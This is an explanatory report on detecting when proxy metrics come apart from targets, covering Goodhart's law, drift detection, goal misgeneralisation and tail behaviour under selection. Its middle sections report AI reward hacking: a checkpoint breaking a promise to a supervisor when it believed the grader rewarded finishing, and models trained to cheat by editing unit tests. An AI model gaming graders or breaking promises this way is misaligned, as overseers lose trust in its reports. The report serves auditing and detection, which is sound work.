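# Detecting when proxy metrics come apart under optimisation

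## Proxies, targets and breaks in the relationship between them

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people optimise, or base decisions on, in place of the target, which is the thing they want. The target is usually costly, slow or impossible to measure in full. For example, developers train language models on scores from another model because human judgement is expensive, and product teams base decisions on clicks because satisfaction is hard to observe. Most proxies are reasonable choices at first because they rose and fell with the target in past data. Problems arise when people keep pushing the proxy up after the two have stopped moving together.

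Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an on-ramp in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving. A controller set the acceleration of the rest, and was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The designers wanted short commutes, but the reward was average speed. This is a sensible proxy under ordinary driving, since people get home sooner when traffic moves faster. Small neural networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to make room. The average commute also got longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

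*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) scores driving controllers by total commute time with a minus sign, so scores nearer zero are better. Human-like driving scored −2.28 thousand, while a controller that optimised speed alone scored −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse. A controller trained directly on commute time scored −0.93 thousand, so it was possible to improve on human-like driving, but optimising speed made the score worse instead.

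The optimiser is whatever changes behaviour to raise the proxy. Here it is a training algorithm, but elsewhere it might be a team that keeps whichever page design gets more clicks. The base policy is how the system behaved before optimisation began. It matters because people judged the proxy to be good by looking at that behaviour. For example, speed was a good proxy for commute time among drivers who merge.

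Optimisation pressure is how far selection or training on the proxy has moved behaviour from the base policy. For language models, researchers usually measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when the new policy has the same probabilities as the base policy, and it grows as the new policy favours choices the base policy rarely made. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted their results against KL divergence. The simplest way to apply pressure is to draw N answers from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The conventional formula for the resulting divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0 for N = 1, about 0.64 for N = 4, and about 8.0 for N = 8,192.

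That last figure is the largest N that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tried in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their set-up also includes a gold measurement, which is the most trusted available measurement of the target and is taken only on a sample because it is expensive. In a company, this might be a careful expert review of 200 answers a week. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model for this measurement and trained much smaller models on its preferences to serve as proxies. "Gold" means only that the measurement is more trusted than the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a large model as the true reward in their language-model experiment, but did not train a policy on it because they had found that enough optimisation pressure could exploit that model too.

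Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave the general warning in July 1975 at a conference in Sydney, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year. Central banks had chosen their monetary targets because of the targets' stable past relationships with incomes and inflation, but those relationships were failing. Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In his first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

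Goodhart's own wording is more useful for detection because it describes a regularity between quantities, which one can estimate and test. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that these regularities can be genuine, rather than flukes in the data, and still depend on the institutions in force when people collected the data.

### Correlation, slope and residual

Three quantities describe how two metrics move together, and data from five invented mornings of traffic are enough to compute all three. The proxy is average speed in km/h, and the target is minutes saved relative to a 40-minute commute. The mean speed is 50 km/h and the mean saving is 10 minutes.

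| Morning | Speed | Minutes saved | Speed − 50 | Minutes − 10 | Product | Line predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 48 | 8 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 6.8 | +1.2 |
| Tue | 49 | 6 | −1 | −4 | 4 | 8.4 | −2.4 |
| Wed | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Thu | 51 | 14 | +1 | +4 | 4 | 11.6 | +2.4 |
| Fri | 52 | 12 | +2 | +2 | 4 | 13.2 | −1.2 |

The products add up to 16. The squared speed deviations add up to 10 and the squared minute deviations to 40.

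The regression slope is 16/10 = 1.6, so each extra km/h goes with 1.6 more minutes saved. The best-fitting straight line predicts 10 + 1.6 × (speed − 50) minutes saved. The correlation is 16/√(10 × 40) = 0.8. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, however steep the line is. A residual is the number of minutes saved on a given morning minus the number the line predicted. Tuesday's residual was 6 − 8.4 = −2.4.

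The three measures can give conflicting results. If every morning next week has the same speed as before but saves 8 minutes less, the correlation will still be 0.8 and the slope 1.6, but every residual from the old line will drop by 8. A dashboard of correlations would show no problem. Something similar happens in practice. Pan and colleagues computed correlations over 30 runs of each controller and found them still high in most of their environments, including cases where optimising the proxy had lowered the true reward. The exception was the merging example, where the correlation was negative.

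### One bad reading, three explanations

In the month after the controller starts running on the invented road, average speed is 55 and the average saving is 10 minutes. The old line predicted a saving of 10 + 1.6 × 5 = 18 minutes, so the residual is −8. The proxy has risen while the target has not changed.

The relationship may not have changed, but the earlier data may have shown only part of it. All five mornings lay between 48 and 52 km/h, where a straight line fits. If the benefit of speed tails off above 52, the optimiser has moved to a region where the proxy carries little information about the target. A morning at 52 would still save about 13 minutes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The gauge has not changed, but the usual link between its reading and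 wind damage fails in a gale. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the blocked on-ramp similarly: human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so the behaviour that made speed look like a good proxy contained almost no such cases.

Alternatively, the relationship itself has changed. Econometricians call it a structural break when the parameters of a statistical relationship, such as the line's slope or height, change at some point in time. If the slope on the invented road has fallen to zero, every speed now saves 10 minutes, including the 52 km/h that used to save 13.2. The optimiser's own actions can cause a break. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who uses a model of local wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind. Outside events, such as roadworks, could also cause a break.

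The fault could instead be in the speed sensors rather than the road. Suppose a software update made them read 5 km/h too high. True speed is then 50 km/h, for which the old line predicts a saving of exactly 10 minutes. The target is no worse than true speed predicts, but the recorded gain in speed never happened.

Changes to the measuring instrument are a routine hazard when one language model grades another's output, because the provider can update the grader without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had two versions of a judge model score the same items. The newer version raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a stricter scoring prompt lowered them by up to 0.23. Li's monitor for product quality reacts only to falling scores and allows a slack of 0.05, so the stricter prompt can trigger a false alarm about the product, while the more lenient judge version cannot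 trigger the alarm. On overall summary quality, where the strict prompt had its largest effect, the old and new scores agreed exactly for only 26% of items.

A morning with a displayed speed of 52 helps distinguish these possibilities. The time saved is about 13.2 minutes if only the region has changed, 10 if the slope has gone to zero, and 5.2 if the sensors read high, because the true speed is then 47. But a structural break of another size could also produce a saving of 5.2 minutes, so data from mornings in the old range can't distinguish a break from a faulty sensor. Someone has to drive past the sensors at a known speed to do that.

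Machine learning distinguishes *virtual drift*, a change in the inputs a system meets, from *real drift*, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, shows that the design of common detectors determines which kind of drift they report. Detectors that monitor a model's errors attribute every alarm to real drift, even when only the inputs have changed, while those that monitor only the inputs miss all changes in the relationship that leave the inputs unchanged. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting real drift typically requires labelled outcomes, which are gold measurements in this report's terms.

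*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a fall in performance into the two parts by comparing both periods on inputs that occur in both. The 52 km/h morning allows the same comparison. If the optimiser has left the old region altogether, the periods share no inputs, and the logs alone are not enough to separate the two parts.

The choice of label also depends on what the log records. In the highway simulation, the rules of the road never changed, so the blocked ramp is only unfamiliar territory to someone who has the position of every car. Someone who has only two columns, speed and commute time, may find that the same speed now goes with longer commutes, and would be correct to report a structural break between those columns. Both are cases of decoupling, a lasting change after which gains in the proxy no longer bring the same gains in the target. A change in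 the measuring instrument can make the proxy and target appear to have decoupled when they have not.

### Why the optimiser carries on

None of these events interrupts the optimiser, and the reason is visible in the problem it solves. Aouad and colleagues write the standard version for language models as follows, where π is the new policy, π₀ the base policy, r̂ the proxy reward and K a limit on optimisation pressure:

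maximise the average of r̂ under π, subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K

The solution does not depend on the gold reward, r, so replacing r with its opposite while holding r̂ fixed would give the same policy. The limit K keeps the policy near the base policy, where the proxy was judged reliable, but it measures only distance from the base policy, not whether the last step helped. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, gold reward first rose with divergence and then, past some point, fell. If the instrument behind r̂ changes, the optimiser follows the new readings just as closely as the old.

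Testing on fresh data, the usual safeguard, does not help much. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on training language models from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, so its proxy score can keep rising on questions it has never seen while its answers become less useful to users. Detecting that decline requires a measurement from outside the objective.

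### False alarms and detection delay

Whoever takes that outside measurement has to decide how bad it must look before they act. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. The usual summary of false alarms is the average run length, the average time a monitor runs before raising one.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conflict with a simulated stream of readings. The readings average 0 up to sample 500 and 0.1 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout, so the shift is too small to see by eye. The monitor keeps a running total that never goes below zero and tends to climb when readings fit the changed state better than the unchanged one. With the alarm threshold at 2, it detects the change 60 samples late. A threshold of 1 would react faster,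 but on the same data it raises a false alarm at sample 112, almost 400 samples before the change.

Adjusting the threshold cannot remove the conflict between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. Just after a change, the monitor has only a few changed readings, and these look much like a few unlucky readings from an unchanged process. Distinguishing the two requires waiting for more readings.

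In theory, when false alarms are already rare, the lowest achievable delay is roughly log(average run length)/D, averaged over the noise and assuming the worst timing of the change. Here D is the KL divergence between the distribution of readings after the change and the one before. For normally distributed readings whose mean moves by d standard deviations, D = d²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 2.3/D readings to the delay, which is 4 or 5 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and 460 for a shift of a tenth of one.

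If each reading is a gold measurement and a team can take 20 a day, the extra protection delays detection by a few hours in the one case and 23 days in the other. Training continues during the delay, and the policy can move further from the target with every step, so later days of delay may do more harm than earlier ones. A worn factory machine, by contrast, may stay about as far out of adjustment as it was on the first day.

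## Why data in which two metrics agree cannot show which one a system pursues

An alarm that compares a proxy with a gold measurement can detect a divergence only after it begins. It would help to know beforehand what the system will do then, but training data in which the two always agree do not contain that information.

Suppose developers want a customer-support assistant to solve as many problems as it can. Metric A is the number of tickets it closes in a day, and metric B is the number of problems it solves that day. During training, the assistant could close a ticket only by solving the problem, so A and B were equal every day. Suppose the trained assistant acts to maximise wA + (1 − w)B, for some weight w between 0 and 1. On a day when both metrics are 10, this equals 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10 for every w. The value doesn't depend on w on any other training day either, so all the weights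 fit the data equally well, and more days of the same kind will not narrow them down.

The weight w starts to matter when A becomes quicker to raise than B. The assistant works for 60 minutes a day, has more tickets than it can handle and needs 6 minutes to solve a problem. After deployment it gains a button that closes a ticket in 2 minutes without solving anything. Solving a problem raises both metrics by 1, which earns 1/6 of a point per minute. The button raises only A and earns w/2 per minute, so it earns more than solving when w is above 1/3.

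| Weight on A | Daily score from solving | Daily score from the button | Tickets closed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

An assistant that gives closing a weight of 0.4 values solving more than closing, yet it solves nothing. The threshold is the ratio of the two times, 2/6, so a button that took 1 minute would lower it to 1/6. The switch at the threshold is abrupt only because each extra ticket counts as much as the last. With diminishing returns, the assistant would solve some tickets and merely close others. In either case, its weights are the same as they were in training, when all four assistants in the table behaved identically.

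### When the metrics almost agree

Real metrics usually disagree now and then, which makes their weights possible to estimate but hard to estimate well. Suppose supervisors give each conversation an overall score, and an analyst regresses those scores on A and B to find how much each counts. If the correlation between A and B is r, the variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the metrics were uncorrelated. This ratio, called the variance inflation factor, arises because the coefficient on A depends only on the part of A that B does not predict, which accounts for 1 − r² of A's variance. At r = 0.99 that share is 1.99%, so the variance is about 50 times larger and the standard error about 7 times larger. A thousand such records give about as much information about the weights as 20 records with uncorrelated metrics.

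The factor is easier to picture when both metrics are yes-or-no judgements, each "yes" half the time. If they disagree in a fraction q of the records, their correlation is r = 1 − 2q.

| Disagreements per 1,000 records | Correlation | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 250 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Strong correlation between A and B does not harm predictions in the same way. If both metrics are on the same scale and each coefficient would have a variance of 1 when the metrics are uncorrelated, the sum of the two coefficients has a variance of 2/(1 + r). That variance is about half as large at r = 0.99 as at r = 0. The regression can therefore predict scores very well wherever A and B move together, even though the weight on each metric remains almost unknown. High accuracy on new data of the same kind is not evidence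 of how the weight is divided between them.

Many patterns that a neural network could learn may explain the training data equally well, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Training still always ends in some particular behaviour, and the network's inductive biases, meaning the patterns that its design and training algorithm favour, determine which one.

### The coin at the end of the level

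*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so collecting coins and running to the end earned the same reward.

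The researchers then placed the coin at random in spots the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Unlike the speed reward in the highway simulation, the CoinRun reward was exactly what the designers wanted, yet the agent still learned to pursue something else.

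A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), illustrates why a test like this needs a baseline. After training on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, its agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since many coins lie on the way to the end, so a high collection rate doesn't show that an agent is pursuing the coin. The trained agent ran past the coin when it was off its path, and the paper plausibly attributes the 3.63-point difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

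Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, so that the two goals differed, greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more random levels improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But these quantities do not carry over to other tasks. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

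The two goals don't have to agree perfectly in training either. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

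Moving the coin also could not show whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, because every level had a wall at its right-hand end. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The critic and the part that chose actions had learned different proxies, so anyone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

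### When one of the aims is to please the grader

Training on varied levels can correct the CoinRun agent because the reward moves with the coin. This remedy is much weaker when the competing aim is the reward itself. Developers train many language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' outputs. A model could learn to do what the developers intend or what the grader rewards. These are the same on every correctly graded task, however varied the tasks are. On incorrectly graded tasks they differ, and training favours doing what the grader rewards.

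*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates these aims. The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The test changes those beliefs and checks whether the behaviour changes too.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. When the researchers tried it on OpenAI's gpt-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users would want. They therefore trained models further on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and textbooks that presented the new preference as fact. The documents described only what people or graders preferred and never showed an AI model acting on those preferences.

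A single new belief would still be ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language, and starts to write more of them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. So the researchers trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favours comprehensions and users favour ordinary loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference:

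grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when users favour them

If a model wrote comprehensions 90% of the time in the first copy and 20% in the second, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed preference for comprehensions would write them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero.

The researchers checked the measure on three models that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training from a base that already favoured the grader. They also tested two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests.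 With that training, the average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points rather than 33 for one model, and 15 rather than 2 for the other.

The next experiment used four checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the model generally deferring more to whatever the documents described. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some longer ones.

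The most striking result came from a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but can finish the job only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the developers had tested only under the belief that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint would have looked more honest than the early one. The gap between the honesty rates under the two beliefs is also more trustworthy than either rate alone, because the researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the models more honest under both beliefs.

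This evidence comes from one training run of one family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the test did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to rework their documents and training recipe extensively before the measure became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

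### Varied training can favour the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents van der Weij and colleagues' mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

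Suppose a training run rewards 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by at most 100 of them. With 500 environments, that falls to 2, while the strategy "work out what the grader checks, and do that" can be reinforced by all 1,000 in either case. Diversity also favours reward-seeking in the toy model in *Physics of RL*. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity this takes.

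Doing what the developers intend also works across environments, so the count does not imply that training will favour pleasing the grader. It does imply that varied tasks both break accidental links, such as the one between coins and walls, and strengthen general strategies, including unwanted ones. The o3 results are compatible with this but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run instead of runs with more and less varied tasks.

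### Auditing for disagreements

The audit begins by counting the training records in which the two metrics would favour different actions. If the target is hard to measure, the developers have to rely on a sample, and finding no disagreements in a sample doesn't rule them out. Suppose experts check 300 of the support assistant's closed tickets and find that it solved every one. If 1% of all closed tickets were unsolved, a sample of 300 would still contain no unsolved tickets about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 100,000 training tickets could contain 1,000 disagreements, or none. The kind of disagreement matters as well. Solved tickets that someone forgot to close would lower the correlation, but they include no case where pressing the button was a bad idea.

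Next, the developers build cases in which the metrics disagree but which otherwise resemble training. For the support assistant, they offer the button in a test environment, with tickets like those it has already handled. In a strange environment, the assistant could fail because it was confused, and that failure would not show what it was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues separated levels in which the agent died or got stuck from those in which it ran past the coin. Where possible, the cases should also come in mirrored pairs, like the two copies of each model in the reward-seeking test, so that a fixed habit cancels out.

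The results then need to be compared with those of a system that ignores the target, over enough cases to make the comparison meaningful. The 3.63-point difference in CoinRun, for example, would reach twice its standard error only with about 1,500 separate levels for each agent. A test in which the two aims lead to opposite actions nearly every time needs far fewer levels. Placing the coin where an agent running to the right would never touch it is therefore better than scattering coins at random and running more levels.

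All of this should happen before deployment, while the developers can still change the training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend also auditing checkpoints during training. A series of checkpoints can reveal a trend like the one in o3, where the early results alone would have caused less concern.

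If the training data contain too few disagreements, collecting them deliberately is much more efficient than collecting more data in general. For example, if two yes-or-no metrics disagree in 50 of 10,000 records, the variance inflation factor is 50. Adding 474 disagreements, split evenly between the two directions, raises the rate to 5% and cuts the factor to 5.3. Getting equally precise weights from ordinary records would take about 90,000 more of them. These figures measure the information in the data, but a network may not use it, as the maze agent showed. The developers should therefore keep some of the new cases out of training and test on those. They should also check that the reward is right in the cases they add, because a grader that gives full marks for pressing the button would teach the assistant to press it.

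Even a careful audit covers only the disagreements that someone thought of. Moving the coin could not distinguish an agent that runs right from one that runs to the wall, and the reward-seeking test compares only the parties named in its documents. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they left out, such as OpenAI's published model specification, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Historical records, like those of the human drivers in the highway example, are a poor guide to the missing disagreements because they contain only what people or earlier systems did.

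## How selecting on one metric weakens its link to another

A disagreement too rare to notice in historical records can still matter under selection, because the cases in which a proxy is much too high are among its highest scores. The simplest model of this is

proxy = target + error

Suppose a language model writes many answers and a grader scores them. The target is an answer's quality relative to the average answer. The error is everything else that affects the score, such as a confident tone, and it is independent of quality.

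### Normal errors

Suppose a proxy score is the sum of a target and an error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, they contribute the same amount on average. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected target of 2, and in general the expected target is half the score. If the variances differ, the target's expected share of the score equals its share of the total variance. For example, if the error has three times the target's variance, the expected target is a quarter of the score.

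The winning answer is therefore worse than its score suggests. Stricter selection still finds better answers, but it weakens the correlation between proxy and target among the answers selected. The correlation is 0.71 across all answers, 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy, and 0.22 among the top 0.01%, while the average target rises from 1.9 in the top 1% to 2.8 in the top 0.01%. The correlation falls because the selected answers have similar scores and differ mainly in how the score splits into target and error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this correlation goes to zero in the limit, but extremely slowly. A team that tracks correlation only among accepted outputs could therefore raise an alarm about a system that is still improving.

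### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. It exceeds 10 once in 1,000 answers, whereas a normal error with standard deviation 1 exceeds 10 about once in 10²³.

If only answers that score above 10 are accepted, an answer of average quality needs an error above 10 to pass, which has a probability of 1/1,000. An answer that is one unit better needs an error above 9, which has a probability of 1/729, so it is only 1.37 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, the ratio is 100³/99³, or about 1.03. As the threshold rises, quality has less effect on which answers pass, and the accepted answers come to resemble a random sample. For a large threshold t, their average quality is about 3/t.

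With the normal error, an extra unit of quality makes an answer about 15,000 times as likely to score above 10, and the ratio keeps growing with the threshold. With an exponential error, the ratio is the same at every high threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out the exponential case for a target between 0 and 1, and found that past a certain point the correlation between the metric and the target is exactly zero, so stricter selection neither helps nor harms.

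The table uses the same normal target with each kind of error.

| Share of answers accepted | Average target, normal error | Average target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 2.8% | 1.62 | 1.11 |
| 1.1% | 1.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.11% | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.004% | 2.96 | 0.10 |

Across all answers, the heavy-tailed proxy correlates more strongly with the target than the other proxy does (0.76 versus 0.71). It is also slightly better when about a tenth of the answers pass. But it is worse under strict selection, so a team that compared the two proxies under mild selection would choose the wrong one for strict selection.

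In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results for independent errors. If the target has no upper limit and the error's tail thins fast enough, as a normal tail does, the expected target grows without limit as selection strengthens. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected target returns to its value before selection.

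### Benign, weak and strong forms

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies outcomes by what happens as the proxy threshold rises towards its maximum.

| Form | What happens to the average target | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed target, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, though the correlation fades to zero | Normal target and normal error |
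| Weak | Stays below a ceiling that is short of its maximum | Light-tailed target, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed target, heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the target is low |

The strong form needs an error that depends on the target. When the error is independent, items with higher target values need a smaller error to pass the threshold, so selecting on the proxy can't make the average target lower than no selection at all. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, worse items tend to have larger errors. With one choice of parameters, the average target is 1 before selection and roughly 1/m² among items that score above a threshold m, or about 0.01 when m is 10.

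El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" and "strong" differently, calling Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between proxy and target among the top scores is near zero and strong when it is negative. By their definition, the law is strong for a bounded target with an independent power-law error, although the target's average only falls back to its value before selection.

They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measured and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a real satisfaction of only 986, while the highest real satisfaction of any setting was 56,539. Their model is deliberately simple, but it shows that the setting with the highest measured satisfaction can be a poor choice even when the correlation is 0.8.

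### Four mechanisms

The shape of the tails determines how much loss selection can cause, but not why the proxy and the target differ. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens when selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. The student with the top mark in a large class is probably good, but probably also had a lucky day. Extremal Goodhart happens when selection moves a system to a region where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. If a grader learned from answers where the longer ones were always better, it will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

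In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't have the usual effect on the target. For example, a teacher who alters the marks raises the scores, but the students haven't learned any more. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The model with normal errors contains only the regressional mechanism, and in this model the target never falls as the proxy rises. If gold measurements do fall, either the errors are not normal or another mechanism is involved.

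### Reward hacking and distance from the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes reward functions that were uncorrelated with the true reward from the start, as well as policies that are merely mediocre. It also excludes a policy that has lost most of its earlier gains but still earns slightly more true reward than the base policy, so a team that waits for reward hacking in this sense will notice decoupling late.

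They proved a lower bound on the true gain, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which, like the KL divergence, compares how often the new policy does something with how often the base policy did it. KL is the average of log(new/base) and χ² is the average of new/base, minus 1, with both averages taken over what the new policy does. Suppose the new policy blocks the on-ramp half the time. If the base policy blocked it once in 1,000 times, KL is 2.8 and χ² is 249. If the base policy blocked it once in a million times, KL rises only to 6.2, while χ² rises to about 250,000.

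The bound follows from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder therefore accounts for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from true reward.

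If r = 0.8 and we choose the best of 16 answers by a normally distributed proxy, the expected proxy gain is 1.77 and χ² is 7.3. The guaranteed true gain is then (1.77 − 0.6 × 2.69)/0.8, or about 0.19. With r = 0.99, the guarantee rises to 1.40. For the best of 64 answers at r = 0.8, the bound guarantees no improvement, although the normal model predicts a true gain of about 1.9. The bound is therefore useful as a cautious test of safety, but it is a poor estimate of how much selection it takes to cause problems.

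Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence instead. Kwa and colleagues proved that this is not enough when the proxy is heavy-tailed. With the 1/x³ tail from earlier, answers score above a million with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that produces one such answer in 100,000 raises the average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

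Kwa and colleagues then sampled the scores of two open reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score outputs. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for unusual text that earned very high scores. If a model had produced the best of this text 1% of the time, the KL divergence would have been 13.35 and the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality.

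Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments: the highway, a simulated pandemic where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, a simulated diabetes patient where the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. They compared penalties on the policy's choice of actions with penalties on its occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

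| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
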